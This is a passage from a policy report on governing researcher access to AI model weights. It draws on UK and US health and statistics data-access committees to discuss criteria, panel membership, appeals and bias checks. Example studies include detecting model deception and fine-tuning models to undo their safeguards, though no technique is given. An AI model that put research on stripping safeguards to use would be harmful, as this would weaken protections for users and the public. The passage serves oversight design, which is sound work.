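| Understanding social or economic trends | No, if read literally | No, if read literally | No |
| Improving existing research | Yes, on detecting deception | Yes, on testing safeguards | Unlikely |

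Each application meets at least one ground. The basic-science study of deception has no stronger case than the others, because the ground that would suit it best covers only society and the economy. A weights scheme should extend that ground to how AI systems work and behave. It should also name developers' safety claims in the replication ground and drop the preference for UK beneficiaries, since people in many countries use the same models.

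The paid evaluation raises a problem under the UK criteria because the firm's primary purpose may be to help one client decide what to buy, and a confidential report to the bank would not meet the publication rule. If the firm agreed to publish its findings, it would have a reasonable case for approval. Its fee should not decide the outcome, but it creates conflicts of interest that need separate rules.

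An approver can't use these grounds to distinguish the deception study from the fine-tuning study, although the second would create copies of the model with weaker safeguards. The grounds also give no reason to offer the bank's evaluator less access than the university team. In official statistics, the main danger is that someone identifies a person in the data, which de-identification, secure rooms and output checks address. With model weights, the experiment itself may create the danger. The approver therefore needs three more criteria.

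The first would cover the need for access: *The applicant must list the operations she needs to perform on the model, and explain why she could not answer her question with less access or with a model whose weights are public.* The proposed UK condition on necessary data and the Census Bureau's old requirement of a clear need for non-public data are precedents. Under the 2018 UK code, researchers must also consider less burdensome alternatives, but they may reject one that would be too expensive or would reduce quality too much. A weights scheme needs the same allowance, because otherwise a developer could always suggest that the researcher study an older, weaker model.

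The deception team can meet this criterion. It could develop its method on an open-weight model, but it has to read this model's activations to find out what this model represents. The fine-tuning team only needs to train the model, which it can do through an interface without handling the parameters directly. The evaluation firm can probably answer the bank's question with queries. If it thinks it needs more access, it should say which leaks queries would miss.

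A criterion on the method's hazards might read: *The applicant must identify anything dangerous that the work would create, including altered models, and show how they will contain and delete it.* The deception study would be low-risk if the team only observed the model and disabled small parts of it during a session, but it would need closer review if they planned to train the model to deceive more skilfully. The evaluation firm's ordinary queries would create little of concern.

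The fine-tuning study needs the strongest justification. Its reviewers should ask whether the team could get the same answer with a harmless substitute. The team might train the model to refuse questions about an innocuous subject, such as gardening, and then see how much further training it takes to undo the refusal. That result might not apply to the model's real safeguards, which the developer may have trained differently. If the team still needed to test those, it could use copies that have no internet connection and that the environment deletes after each run.

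The third new criterion would cover the risk of misuse: *The applicant must describe how someone could misuse the findings, and name the details she would withhold. Damage to a developer's reputation or sales does not count as misuse.* The final sentence stops a company from classing bad news about its product as dangerous information. The deception team's findings might help others build models that evade detection, but the team could usually publish its method, since other laboratories need it to check the work.

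The fine-tuning team should be free to report how often safeguards failed and how much training it took to make them fail. It might have to withhold the training examples that worked best. The UK's proposed exception is a useful model because the reason for any omission would be on a public register. But its wording would need to cover details that would materially help someone cause serious harm, rather than details that jeopardise the research's contribution. If the evaluation firm finds a weakness in the deployed product that criminals could exploit, it should tell the developer and allow a fixed time for a repair before publishing.

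An approver should first use these criteria to set conditions, and refuse a project only if no workable conditions would make its risks acceptable. It should also record what the public would lose by a refusal. Under this test, the deception team would get access to activations and temporary ablations. The evaluation firm would be allowed to query the model if the bank agreed to publication. The fine-tuning team would start with the harmless substitute and move to the real safeguards only if the first results did not answer the question.

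## Choosing who sits on the approval committee

Reviewers need a lot of judgement to apply written criteria. Two reviewers could agree that the fine-tuning team must contain its altered models but disagree about whether an offline server is enough. Whoever designs an approval process therefore has to decide whose judgement to rely on.

### What a data access committee does

In health and genomics, a data access committee usually decides who may use controlled data. *Data Access Committees* (Cheah and Piasecki, 2020) presents this as an alternative to releasing de-identified health records without restriction, which could lead to misuse or breaches of confidentiality. *From the principles of genomic data sharing* (Shabani, Knoppers and Borry, 2015) reports that the decision usually goes to an independent commission instead of being left to the scientist who collected the data, because the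 studies are complex and raise ethical and legal issues.

A research ethics committee examines how a study will treat its participants, often before anyone has collected data, while a data access committee checks whether a new applicant's plans for existing data fit the terms on which people gave them. A geneticist may need approval from both, and an archive's access committee can refuse a study that her university's ethics committee has approved if the study falls outside the donors' consent. An ethics committee would often have little to examine in research on model weights, since ablating a network involves no human participants.

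*Better governance, better access*, a paper on a committee that handled access requests for several long-running British studies, says such committees check that a request is consistent with the participants' consent and the original study's aims. They also consider whether the new research could identify someone, reveal an undiagnosed disease or bring the original study into disrepute, and whether it would unreasonably damage the intellectual property or past work of the people who built the dataset.

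A long-running study has a legitimate reason to protect its reputation, because volunteers who lose trust in it may drop out. An AI developer has no such volunteers, so a panel that approves access to model weights should not consider whether a project could bring the developer into disrepute.

*Controlled Access under Review* (Shabani, Dyke and colleagues, 2015) warns that data producers' conflicts of interest can distort access decisions, particularly when the producers help to run the committee, and may lead them to withhold data. Many committees nonetheless begin as internal bodies. *Sharing Individual-Level Health Research Data* describes the committee at Cheah's own research unit in Bangkok, which then consisted of the unit's senior staff, including researchers and the chief operating officer.

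Lawson, Rahimzadeh and colleagues (2024) surveyed committee members at genomic repositories around the world for *Achieving Procedural Parity in Managing Access to Genomic and Related Health Data*. Repositories in different countries had similar procedures and systemic problems, and members generally tried to balance efficiency, quality and compliance. These findings reflect how members see their own work, which applicants might describe differently. The survey also can't establish whether committees withhold data in the way Shabani, Dyke and colleagues feared.

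### Four committees and their independence

The NIH staffs its dbGaP committees with federal employees. UK Biobank, a charity that holds health and genetic data on half a million volunteers, decides through its staff and an access committee that answers to its board. In both cases, the organisation that holds the data decides who can use it. This matters less at the NIH than it might elsewhere, because university teams collected much of the data in dbGaP and the committee members have no research head start to protect.

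Two British bodies, the Research Accreditation Panel and the Advisory Group for Data, give outsiders a larger role. The panel approved the economist's project. The advisory group advises NHS England, which runs the health service in England, on requests to use patient data.

| | Research Accreditation Panel | Advisory Group for Data |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | Independent | Independent |
| Other outsiders | At least six senior researchers | Specialists and lay people, who must form a majority |
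| Data holders | At least three people from UK departments and devolved governments, plus one for the National Statistician | Three seats for NHS England |
| Lay members | None | Two in June 2026 |
| Power | Accredits or rejects projects | Advises NHS England, which decides |
| Quorum | Four, with at least one independent member | Five, with at least three independent members |
| Secretariat | UK Statistics Authority staff | NHS England staff |

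The UK Statistics Authority lists seven of the panel's 18 members, including the chair, as independent. The terms of reference don't define "independent". The Authority's page also labels a deputy director at HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC) independent, apparently by mistake, since it lists him with the government departments. Some independent members have left government but still have close ties to the research data system. One is a former chief methodology officer at ONS, and another is chief executive of Research Data Scotland, which works to widen access to public data.

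Every member assigned to an application by correspondence must approve it, so a single independent member or official can block a project. This makes the number of each on the committee matter less. Members must declare outside interests and withdraw from decisions where they have, or would appear to have, a conflict.

NHS England's *Roles and responsibilities of Advisory Group for Data (AGD) members* says that independent members do not have a substantive employment contract with NHS England and do not represent any other organisation. Three NHS England officers, responsible for data protection, patient confidentiality and data analysis, nominate the internal members.

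The group's predecessor, the Independent Group Advising on the Release of Data (IGARD), gave the data holder no seats. NHS Digital, which then controlled much of England's health data, had set up IGARD to scrutinise everything it released. An earlier group had covered only hospital records and one mental health dataset, according to UKAuthority's *IGARD takes over from DAAG*. IGARD began with an independent chair, six specialists and three lay members, the news site HTN reported. NHS Digital's *Independent Group Advising on the Release of Data (IGARD) Minutes of meeting* (2023), from the group's last days, still listed NHS Digital's staff separately from the members.

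NHS England took over NHS Digital in February 2023. Nicola Byrne, the National Data Guardian, accepted that the merger would be more efficient but saw "an inherent tension" in one organisation both guarding the data and wanting to use them (Patient Safety Learning, *NHSE must ‘demonstrate it is trustworthy’ on data says watchdog*). A former chair of NHS Digital had already called the plan a "grave error", according to Computer Weekly.

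The Department of Health and Social Care's *NHS England's protection of patient data* (May 2023) calls for an advisory group with an independent chair and an independent majority, and for NHS England's own requests to be scrutinised as rigorously as anyone else's. By law, NHS England must have regard to this guidance, which is a weaker duty than having to follow it.

Independent members hold a majority at a meeting only if enough of them attend. NHS England's *Advisory Group for Data (AGD)* (2025) records an October 2025 meeting with three independent members and three from NHS England, where only two of the independent members were present for several items. When all six were present, one NHS England member would have abstained if a vote had been needed. When only two independent members were present, abstentions would have left too few NHS England members, so the group met without a quorum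 or an independent majority, under a clause for exceptional circumstances. Those present suggested counting how often this happened in a year.

### Whether data holders should vote

Officials from the department that holds a dataset know what is in it. Someone from HMRC, for example, can tell the panel that payroll records omit the self-employed, and keep a researcher from starting a project that couldn't work. Departments may also share data more readily if they have a say in the rules.

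A UK department can protect its data by refusing to share it, so it doesn't need a seat on the panel for that. The panel's terms of reference say that the data holder should normally approve a project before the panel considers it. A department with a member on the panel therefore gets two chances to stop a study it dislikes.

In May 2025 the panel had to consider a project before HMRC, one of the data holders, had agreed to it. Officials wanted to analyse business growth using data from ONS and HMRC. The Authority's head of legal and data services advised that the accreditation criteria did not require HMRC's prior approval. The panel accredited the project for ONS data only and arranged to reconsider it once HMRC had decided. The UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel Minutes* (2025) record a worry that applicants might use a panel decision to pressure data holders. A developer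 would probably have the same worry. But if applicants need the developer's agreement first, the panel never sees the studies that the developer turns down.

Recusal doesn't fully solve the conflict. At its October 2025 meeting, the Advisory Group for Data reviewed an application from NHS England. The group's three NHS England members declared the link, confirmed that they had no other involvement with the application, and took part. They may have been fair, but their employer still wanted the data. Every application to use a developer's weights would put the developer's staff on the committee in a similar position, because the study would concern their employer's product.

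A weights panel should therefore hear from the developer without giving it a vote. The developer's engineers could explain in writing what an experiment would cost and which outputs might expose the parameters, and the applicant could reply. The panel would then get most of the benefit of the engineers' knowledge.

### Advice or a binding decision

The Advisory Group for Data can advise against an application but can't refuse it. It advised against three applications at one meeting in June 2026, and NHS England's *Advisory Group for Data (AGD)* (2026) states that NHS England makes the decision on each.

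One of the three came from University College London, for a study of the health of mothers involved in family court cases. The group thought the study important and the extra data justified. It objected because the applicant had not explained clearly which data could identify people, and because the applicant's public information did not cover the study's expansion to children. The group also urged NHS England to find out whether the researchers could work in its secure environment instead of receiving a copy of the data. NHS England's representative promised to seek further advice before the application proceeded.

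Advice of this kind can improve a project while leaving the decision with the body legally responsible for the data. The group also advises on precedents, which shape later cases it does not review. In *A new chapter for the Advisory Group for Data*, Fistein, who had recently become the group's chair, counts its advice on precedents among its main contributions.

However, the host can ignore the advice or put pressure on the people who give it. In July 2023 an NHS England committee discussed having the group audited, to make sure its decisions were not "unnecessarily disruptive to delivery and transformation". In answer to a parliamentary question about this, the government described the group as central to protecting the data after the merger (Parallel Parliament, *Question to the Department of Health and Social Care*). Publicity gives the group some defence. Its published minutes should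 summarise its advice on each request, and members who disagree can have their disagreement recorded.

The Research Accreditation Panel makes the final decision on the projects that come before it. When Research Data Scotland proposed a Scottish service to review projects under the same law, the panel supported it on condition that the panel continued to make the final decision on accreditation, according to the UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel minutes 31 March 2025* (2025). Research Data Scotland's chief executive was among the independent members present, but the minutes don't record whether he took part in that discussion.

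Applicants need a way to appeal binding decisions. An applicant rejected by the Research Accreditation Panel can appeal against its procedure, but not against its judgement of the project. The National Statistician then convenes an appeals panel that includes the Research Accreditation Panel's chair or a delegate. A scheme for access to model weights should bar anyone who took part in the original decision from hearing the appeal.

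An advisory panel would be a poor choice for model weights. NHS England answers to ministers and Parliament, and has a legal duty to consider the guidance that created its advisers. But a developer that ignored its own advisers would face only bad publicity, and perhaps none if the panel's minutes were confidential. The developer should agree by contract to accept the panel's decisions, with a narrow right to suspend a study over an immediate security threat. It would have to give the panel written reasons, and the panel could then lift the suspension.

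### Lay members, term limits and the secretariat

Participants in the 2022 public dialogue wanted diverse public panels to help judge projects. The Research Accreditation Panel still has no lay members, as the National Data Guardian (2025) and her advisers pointed out when ONS consulted them about its use of health data. Her advisers welcomed ONS's suggestion to add health experts to the panel, but also discussed how to bring in the public's views.

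Lay members can ask whether a benefit would matter to anyone outside the field, and their presence makes specialists explain themselves. Some people doubt that a few individuals can speak for a large population. The Bangkok unit raised this problem when it considered adding community representatives, because it was unclear who would count as one. It also considered independent lay members, who don't have to claim to represent anybody. NHS England takes a similar approach and recruits people who have been patients, carers or research participants, or who have experience of public engagement.

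However, reserving seats for lay members doesn't guarantee that any will attend. Both of the advisory group's lay members missed the June 2026 meeting at which it advised against three applications. The quorum rule counts independent members but doesn't require any of them to be lay. A weights panel could require at least one lay member to attend any decision that sets a precedent.

Term limits are newer. The UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel minutes 23 June 2025* (2025) records arguments for and against them. Members thought regular turnover was healthy, but didn't want to replace committed colleagues with people who cared less, or lose several at once. New members also take time to become useful. But turnover gives a panel a chance to fill gaps in its skills. Panel members had just seen the results of a skills survey, which suggested large gaps in business and economic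 research, though some suspected that the survey's categories exaggerated them.

The panel limited members' terms to five years, with a possible three more, starting in March 2026. Existing members' earlier service doesn't count, so the limit will not remove anyone for some time, and people who sit on the panel because of their office are exempt. Renewal depends partly on attendance and performance. Three-year terms with staggered endings would be more suitable for a committee that approves research on model weights, because methods there change quickly. A limit also gives members less time to grow close to the developer whose models they review.

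Both British bodies rely on the host organisation for their staff. Those staff know the systems and can chase missing documents, but relying on them also gives the host influence that doesn't appear in the voting rules. The Authority's legal and data team runs the panel's secretariat and works with the chair to oversee the appointment of members. Because the panel now sees only the applications that need independent advice, the staff who sort applications also affect which ones it considers.

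A developer that employed the secretariat of a weights panel could slow down an awkward application or describe it unfavourably without casting a vote. A separate body should employ those staff, even if developers pay for them through a compulsory fee. The panel should also be able to review any application that the staff have handled on their own.

### Who could judge research on model weights

A weights panel would need at least two people who have done interpretability research. They would judge whether an ablation could answer the applicant's question, and whether an open-weight model would do instead. A security engineer would check whether the requested outputs could help someone reconstruct the parameters. A lawyer would check the contract, including who is liable if something leaks. Two public members would consider whether the expected benefit justified the risk.

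Only some studies need specialists in biology or cyberattacks. If a team wanted to fine-tune a model on virology, a biologist could say whether the resulting model would help someone make a weapon, or whether a harmless substitute would test the same thing, but she would have little to add to a study of flattery. *The EuRRECa Project as a Model for Data Access and Governance Policies* describes a European registry of rare endocrine and bone conditions that keeps a core committee and calls in experts to suit each application. A panel that approves access to model weights could do the same, provided that the panel, rather than the developer, chose the experts.

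Finding people with no stake in the result is harder. Much of the relevant experience is inside the companies, as Bucknall and Trager's sample of safety papers suggested. Academics have ties too. They may run experiments on credits from a developer, hold shares from an earlier job, or hope to work for the company. Reviewers from a rival developer would have a different conflict of interest, since they would see confidential details of a competitor's model and might welcome a damaging study of it.

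Excluding everyone with any tie would leave the panel short of expertise, so the rules should distinguish between kinds of tie. The Advisory Group for Data does this case by case. At its June 2026 meeting, one member declared a professional link to University College London during one application and stayed, but left the room for another application from a company she used to have a professional link with. On a weights panel, nobody who currently works for a frontier developer or owns shares in one should be a voting member. Past employment or research funding from a developer should keep a member out of decisions about that developer for a fixed number of years, but she could still review studies of other companies' models.

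Such rules would often remove several members from the same decision. The advisory group had six independent members in October 2025, and ordinary absences alone prevented it from keeping three of them in the meeting throughout. A weights panel would need a reserve of qualified people, perhaps four or five researchers for its two interpretability seats, and a rule that at least one of these researchers with no tie to the developer concerned must take part in every decision.

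The best place to look for reviewers is among researchers who work on open-weight models, because they have the technical skill and did not need a developer's permission to acquire it. Some will want access to private weights themselves, and they should not review applications that compete with their own. They may also know less about a company's systems than its own engineers do, so the committee should be able to question those engineers before it votes.

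## Deciding applications consistently and checking for bias

Even a well-chosen panel may treat two similar applications differently, especially if different people handle them. In UK official statistics, staff now decide more than half of project applications, and small groups of panel members decide the rest.

### How the UK panel sorts its applications

In 2021 the Research Accreditation Panel put every project through the same process, which took 19 working days on average. Its secretariat can now accredit simple, low-risk projects that pass the panel's standard check, the Project Accreditation Tool. More complex projects, including any that need new links between datasets, go to a few panel members with suitable expertise, who have five working days to respond.

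According to the UK Statistics Authority, the secretariat handled 55% of projects in 2025 and averaged 0.63 working days on each, while panel members handled the other 45% and averaged 3.1 days. The mean for all projects is therefore (0.55 × 0.63) + (0.45 × 3.1), or about 1.74 days. Rounding would explain the difference from the published figure of 1.75.

Leaving simple cases to staff explains only part of the improvement, since complex projects also take far less than 19 days. The panel used to decide applications at monthly meetings, so an application that arrived at a random time would have waited about ten working days on average for the next meeting. Members now review applications online as they come in, and may also be quicker because they see fewer.

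The 1.75 days cover only the panel's own review, not the earlier feasibility and ethics checks, the data holders' decisions, or the later work of preparing the data and opening a project space. The median of 50 working days from submission to approval is for a different period and a different kind of average, but it suggests that the panel accounts for little of a researcher's wait. According to the UK Statistics Authority, the panel asked in March 2025 for standardised figures on how long secure environments take to deliver their services.

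Approval can become faster without the process improving. ONS reported shorter approval times after it introduced a new application system, but in *The Project Accreditation Service for the Secure Research Service (PASS)* it attributed this partly to a fall in applications.

Staff can also make mistakes when they sort applications. Sending a simple project to the panel delays the researcher by a few days, but if staff accredit a risky project themselves, no independent member sees it before the work starts. Periodic reports to the panel may not reveal this mistake, because staff are unlikely to report a risk they failed to notice. A weights panel should therefore re-examine a random sample of the original applications.

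*The governance structure for data access in the DIRECT consortium* describes a similar system in a European medical research project. A small executive group approved requests that clearly fell within the project's scope and passed harder ones to the full committee and, if necessary, to the management board. Some members of the executive group had helped write the access policy. When a request exposed a gap in the rules, they could decide the case and also get the rules changed.

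Applicants may also get different opportunities to explain their projects. In May 2025 government officials presented two projects to the UK panel in person and answered members' questions, according to the UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel minutes 15 May 2025* (2025). One was the business-growth study that HMRC had not yet agreed to. The projects were unusually broad, which may justify hearing from the officials in person. But a university researcher with an equally complicated project should get the same chance, and a weights panel should set a rule for when applicants may present in person.

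Voting rules can also give the same application different chances of approval at committees whose members are equally strict. In the survey of genomic committee members by Lawson and colleagues, 41% said their committee needed unanimous agreement and another 41% said a majority was enough. Suppose each reviewer has an independent 80% chance of approving a borderline project. If three reviewers must all agree, as on the UK panel, the project has a 51% chance of approval (0.8³). If two of the three are enough, it has a 90% chance.

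### Matching requests to consent by computer

Genomic committees also disagree about what consent forms mean. *The Data Use Ontology to streamline responsible access to human biomedical datasets* (Lawson, Cabili and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a form that prohibits "commercial use". Some committees take this to exclude companies, while others take it to exclude any commercial purpose, whoever the applicant is. Committees may also change their interpretation over time.

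The Data Use Ontology is a standard vocabulary that replaces such phrases with terms a computer can read. It grew out of 19 consent codes that Dyke and colleagues proposed in 2016, as *Getting your DUCs in a row* explains. By June 2021 it had 25 terms of two kinds. Permission terms state what research is allowed, such as general research or research on a specific disease. Modifiers add conditions, such as requiring the applicant to collaborate with the original researchers.

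The permission terms form a hierarchy. General research includes health research, which includes research on a particular disease. A request matches a dataset if its purpose is the same as the permitted use or falls within it, and if it meets any modifiers. A melanoma study could therefore use data released for general research, health research or melanoma research. A heart disease study could not use data released only for melanoma research.

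Lawson, Cabili and colleagues report that data holders had labelled more than 200,000 datasets with these terms by February 2021. The total overstates how widely data holders had adopted the system, because 203,900 of the datasets came from a Japanese biobank network that counted every sample as a dataset. The other organisations had labelled about 2,500 between them.

The Broad Institute, a biomedical research centre in Massachusetts, built the Data Use Oversight System (DUOS) to do the matching. The data holder labels the dataset, the researcher labels her request, and the software compares the labels. It then suggests a decision to the committee, which makes the final one.

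*Empirical validation of an automated approach to data use oversight* (2021) tested DUOS on datasets from the institute's own repository. It expressed 118 of 123 data use limits (96%) and all 52 research proposals in the standard terms, and the software agreed with the human committee in every case. *Leveraging Algorithms to Improve Decision-Making Workflows for Genomic Data Access and Management* (Rahimzadeh, Lawson and colleagues, 2022) reports the comparison as 51 agreements in 51 requests. Perfect agreement on a random sample of that size is still compatible with a true disagreement rate of up to about 6%.

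Later results from the NIH fit that range. Four of its data access committees tried the system to varying degrees, and two tested it on new requests that they also reviewed in the usual way. The system's decisions matched the committees' 95% of the time, according to *Facilitating Efficient and Compliant Data Access Management Through DUOS*, a page from the NIH's genome research institute (NHGRI). The page doesn't give the number of requests or explain the disagreements.

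These rates are hard to interpret without knowing how many requests the committees refused. The US National Cancer Institute approved 93% of requests for data from one of its screening trials. A program that approved everything would have agreed with those reviewers 93% of the time. Researchers who test automated review should therefore report agreement on refusals separately. They should also check who assigned the labels, since software can't correct an applicant's misleading description of a study.

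Software's agreement with a committee doesn't prove that the decision was right. If a committee has always misread a phrase in its consent forms, software that copies its decisions will repeat the mistake. But the software applies the same rule to everyone and keeps a record that an auditor can inspect. In the survey by Lawson and colleagues, 30 of 35 committee members saw better record-keeping as a potential benefit of software. They were more cautious about letting it approve or reject requests without human review. Sixteen were interested but unsure about the technicalities, and eight were not interested.

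A weights panel could use similar software for routine work. Its vocabulary would list operations, such as reading activations or making a temporary ablation, and conditions, such as deleting the altered model afterwards. Requests using only permitted operations could pass without a full review. Each operation would need its own permission because, unlike research purposes, operations can become riskier in combination. The label "fine-tuning" also wouldn't show whether a study was dangerous, since it would cover both training a model to refuse questions about gardening and training it to answer questions about virology.

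### What would reveal gatekeeper bias

An approver can be consistent and still biased, for example if it refuses every study that might embarrass it. Gatekeeper bias is a systematic preference for applicants or questions that suit the approver. In genomics, Shabani and colleagues suggest that this bias could arise because data producers feel they own the data.

An obvious way to look for bias is to compare refusal rates by type of applicant and topic. Suppose a panel that decides on access to model weights receives 30 applications in a year, ten of them for studies that would test a developer's safety claims. It refuses five of those ten and four of the other 20. The difference could suggest bias, but if the nine refusals had fallen at random, five or more would still have gone to the studies testing safety claims about one time in ten. Those studies might also have been riskier or less well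 designed. To check for bias, a small panel would need several years of figures, and outsiders would need to know more about each application.

Published reasons make it easier to compare similar cases. If the panel rejects one fine-tuning study because its server is insecure but approves another that uses the same server, it needs to explain the difference. But a biased reviewer can usually find a reason that sounds legitimate, so reasons are most useful when each cites a specific criterion and the relevant part of the application.

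Blind second review is a more direct test. The panel would take a sample of decided applications, remove the applicants' names and institutions, and give the applications to reviewers who don't know the original results. This is easier if the scheme accredits researchers separately, because reviewers can then judge the project without knowing who proposed it. It is harder in a small field, where a reviewer may recognise a research group from its methods.

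The panel should publish how much more often the two reviews agree than they would by chance. If both sets of reviewers approve 90% of applications, they would agree on 82% by choosing at random (0.9² + 0.1²). Agreement on 90% would then be less than halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Blind review can miss a bias that both sets of reviewers share, such as a preference for one kind of research, so the second set should include people from outside the panel's usual circle.

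### What approval schemes have published

A few health data schemes have published enough to allow part of this analysis. *Data sharing in clinical trials* reports that between November 2012 and October 2016, the National Cancer Institute approved 199 of 215 requests (93%) for data from one cancer screening trial and 214 of 240 (89%) from another. Most of the rejected proposals were not feasible with the available data. The institute's searchable database of approved projects lists each investigator's name and institution, so outsiders can see who got access. They would also need a record of refusals to check whether anyone was treated unfairly.

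Dementias Platform UK, which gives researchers a single route to data from many long-running studies, had a much lower approval rate. *The Dementias Platform UK (DPUK) Data Portal* reports 160 proposals between November 2017 and January 2019. The platform stopped 40 of them at an initial check because they were not specific enough. The rest led to 377 requests, which separate study committees considered.

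| Outcome | Requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 171 | 45% |
| Declined | 80 | 21% |
| Closed after 200 days without a response | 78 | 21% |
| Still in process | 29 | 8% |
| Ended after approval | 19 | 5% |

Of the 80 refusals, 49 were because the data did not exist or were not relevant to the analysis. Bias would be easier to hide in the other 31, which were refused for other reasons. Requests that closed without a response also deserve attention, because they were almost as common as refusals and either the applicant or the study could have failed to reply. An AI developer could likewise block an unwelcome project without refusing it, simply by not replying.

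ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com, a portal for data from drug companies' trials, has gone further in publishing reasons. *Ethics approval in applications for open-access clinical trial data* examined 172 proposals the portal received between June 2014 and February 2017. Counting conditional approvals, the portal approved 52 of the 61 proposals whose applicants said they needed ethics approval (85%) and 90 of the 111 whose applicants said they did not (81%), rates the paper describes as roughly similar. The portal also listed companies' reasons for declining enquiries about other trials, mostly that they could not properly anonymise the data. Bayer had supplied no reasons at that point. Publishing by company is a useful precedent for a weights scheme, because an average across all developers could hide one that refused nearly every request.

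The UK panel's terms of reference commit it to providing a summary of every application it rejects, with reasons, according to the UK Statistics Authority. The Authority's records also show that in 2025, after the survey of members' skills suggested gaps in business and economics, the panel asked for the number of accredited projects in each research area. That December, the panel reviewed metrics on the year's accreditations, but the Authority's minutes don't include the figures. Comparing members' skills with project numbers would be more informative if the panel also counted refusals in each area, since a panel short of economists might be wrongly rejecting economics projects.

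### The missing evidence on disagreement

No published study appears to have measured how often data access committees disagree by giving several of them the same applications, or tested whether equally good applications from different kinds of researcher are equally likely to be approved. The DUOS trials compared software with committees, rather than committees with one another. In their survey, Lawson and colleagues describe data on the outcomes of committee review as "severely limited". Ten of their 35 respondents blamed delays partly on members interpreting data-sharing terms differently, but this doesn't show how often such differences change a decision.

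Researchers have not agreed on what to measure. *Characterizing core outcomes of responsible stewardship for human genomic data*, a 2026 literature review, was meant to inform an initial set of standard outcomes that later work could test.

Ethics review offers some indirect evidence. In a UK survey about approvals for health services research, *Is bureaucracy being busted in research ethics and governance*, respondents complained of inconsistent practice between ethics committees. Their complaints may be justified, but people whose applications went badly have more reason to complain. *Critical Analysis of Assessment Studies of the Animal Ethics Review Process* covers research on inconsistent decisions by committees that review animal experiments. It also describes interviews in which American committee members were unsure what they were supposed to assess. Data access committees may be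 more consistent because they often have a narrower question to answer, but that would need to be measured.

Dementias Platform UK could support such a study, because 84 of its early requests involved more than one cohort. Researchers could compare how different committees responded to the same proposal, after allowing for differences in their data and consent forms. For model weights, an independent body could send identical test applications to several developers.

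### Appeals to the body that refused

An appeal can correct an individual mistake, and a pattern of successful appeals may expose a wider problem. Under the UK panel's terms, an applicant has 28 working days to appeal and must show a departure from the panel's standard procedures or another material irregularity.

The chair of the National Statistician's Data Ethics Advisory Committee hears the appeal with the accreditation panel's chair and one of its independent members, who if possible should not have taken part in the original decision. They must meet within 15 working days of the deadline for appeals, and the applicant must hear the outcome within 15 working days of their decision. The applicant could therefore wait 58 working days after a refusal, plus the time the three take to decide. There is no further appeal.

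The proposed 2026 criteria would give applicants a right to appeal "to the Authority as the accrediting body", according to the UK Statistics Authority. The Authority would therefore review a decision made in its own name. Its appeals panel might still be fair, and someone who knows the criteria well can spot a procedural error quickly. But insiders may share the assumptions behind the refusal, and they have some interest in avoiding the embarrassment of reversing it.

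Limiting appeals to procedural errors is a bigger obstacle to detecting bias. If panel members follow every step correctly but exaggerate a study's risks because they dislike its question, the applicant has no procedural error to point to. She can submit a new application, but the same people may review it. The appeal also covers only the panel's process, so she can't use it to challenge a data holder's refusal to share data.

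A weights scheme should let applicants challenge the reasoning behind a refusal as well as the procedure. A separate body should hear the appeal, and it should include one technical expert chosen by neither the panel nor the developer. It could check whether the evidence supported the stated reason for refusal and whether the panel had approved a comparable study, without repeating the whole review. It should also be able to examine a developer's decision to block an application.

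### The minimum public record

Rahimzadeh and colleagues point out that most data access committees don't publish their decisions. For an outsider to have a realistic chance of detecting bias, a weights panel would need to publish at least the following.

| Published record | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|
| Every application, including those that staff returned, a developer blocked or the applicant withdrew | Whether awkward studies disappear before the panel decides |
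| Type of applicant, topic, operations requested and developer concerned | Whether similar requests have different refusal rates |
| Whether the study would test a developer's public claim | Whether critical studies do worse |
| Dates of each stage, and who was holding the application | Whether someone delays critical studies instead of refusing them |
| Who decided, the result, any conditions and the criterion behind a refusal | Whether staff and panel members apply the criteria in the same way |
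| Results of a yearly blind second review | How much a decision depends on the reviewers |
| Number, grounds and results of appeals | Whether the same mistakes recur |

Applicants should state on the form whether their study tests a developer's claim. If staff added that label after the decision, they could hide a pattern of refusals by labelling the studies differently.

Some applicants won't want rivals to read about an idea they still hope to pursue. The panel could leave out applicants' names and wait a year before publishing the description of a refused project, while including the refusal in its totals straight away. In a field this small, readers may still guess who applied, so applicants should be able to see and correct the description before publication.

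## Handling commercial applicants and conflicts of interest

A company may propose a sound study with a real benefit and still plan to use the results in ways the people in the records would dislike. The approver can also have a financial interest, if it charges applicants or wants what a company is building. British health bodies tightened their rules after three public disputes over these issues.

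### Hospital records for actuaries

In late 2010 a group of actuaries, who calculate risks for insurers, formed a working party on critical illness cover, insurance that pays out if the customer develops a serious disease. They used Hospital Episode Statistics, the records of NHS hospital visits in England, to build a table of illness rates (Institute and Faculty of Actuaries, *Extending the Critical Path*, 2014). One member ran actuarial research at the UK arm of RGA, a reinsurer (a company that insures insurers), according to the biographies in the full report of the same name (Banthorpe, Cleverley and colleagues, 2013).

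In February 2014 the Daily Telegraph presented this as a sale of NHS data to insurers. The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries (2014) denied it, pointing out that the Institute was a non-profit professional body, that the research was public, and that the aim was to make pricing more accurate, which many consumers consider fairer. That answers the complaint about who had the data but not the one about what the work was for, because more accurate prices are good for customers with a low risk of illness and bad for those with a high one.

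The Health and Social Care Information Centre inherited the agreements under which its predecessor, the NHS Information Centre, released data. Its board asked Sir Nick Partridge, one of its directors, to review eight years of releases. *Review of data releases by the NHS Information Centre* (Partridge, 2014) lists 3,059 releases, including 879 to universities and 588 to private companies. For two releases, nobody could say for certain who had received the data.

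The *Data Release Review* (2014) reports on a sample tested by the accountancy firm PwC, which could confirm the necessary committee approval for 109 of 118 releases of identifiable or sensitive data (92%). The other nine all involved hospital records, for which PwC could confirm approval in only 28 of 37 cases (76%). Seven of the nine dated from a period when a contractor, Northgate, handled the releases and kept its files on paper, so the approvals may have existed.

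PwC concluded that there were no significant or systemic failings. Partridge was harsher, writing that it was "not clear if data has been released for appropriate purposes in all cases". His caution seems right, because PwC checked the paperwork for approvals but didn't examine whether recipients used the data as promised. The 92% therefore doesn't measure how often companies broke their purpose limits.

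Three reinsurers still had agreements that let them use hospital data until 2015 or 2016. Partridge had the Centre's chief executive ask them to delete the data early, before the Care Act 2014 restricted potentially identifiable data to purposes that benefit health and social care. He also recommended a single process for all releases, a standard contract with penalties, audits of recipients, a public register of releases and their purposes, and a system that lets outsiders analyse data without receiving a copy.

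The Act limits the purpose of a project, whoever the applicant is. A drug company could satisfy this limit with a study of side effects, but a non-profit body would struggle to satisfy it with a project to help insurers set prices.

### The Royal Free and DeepMind

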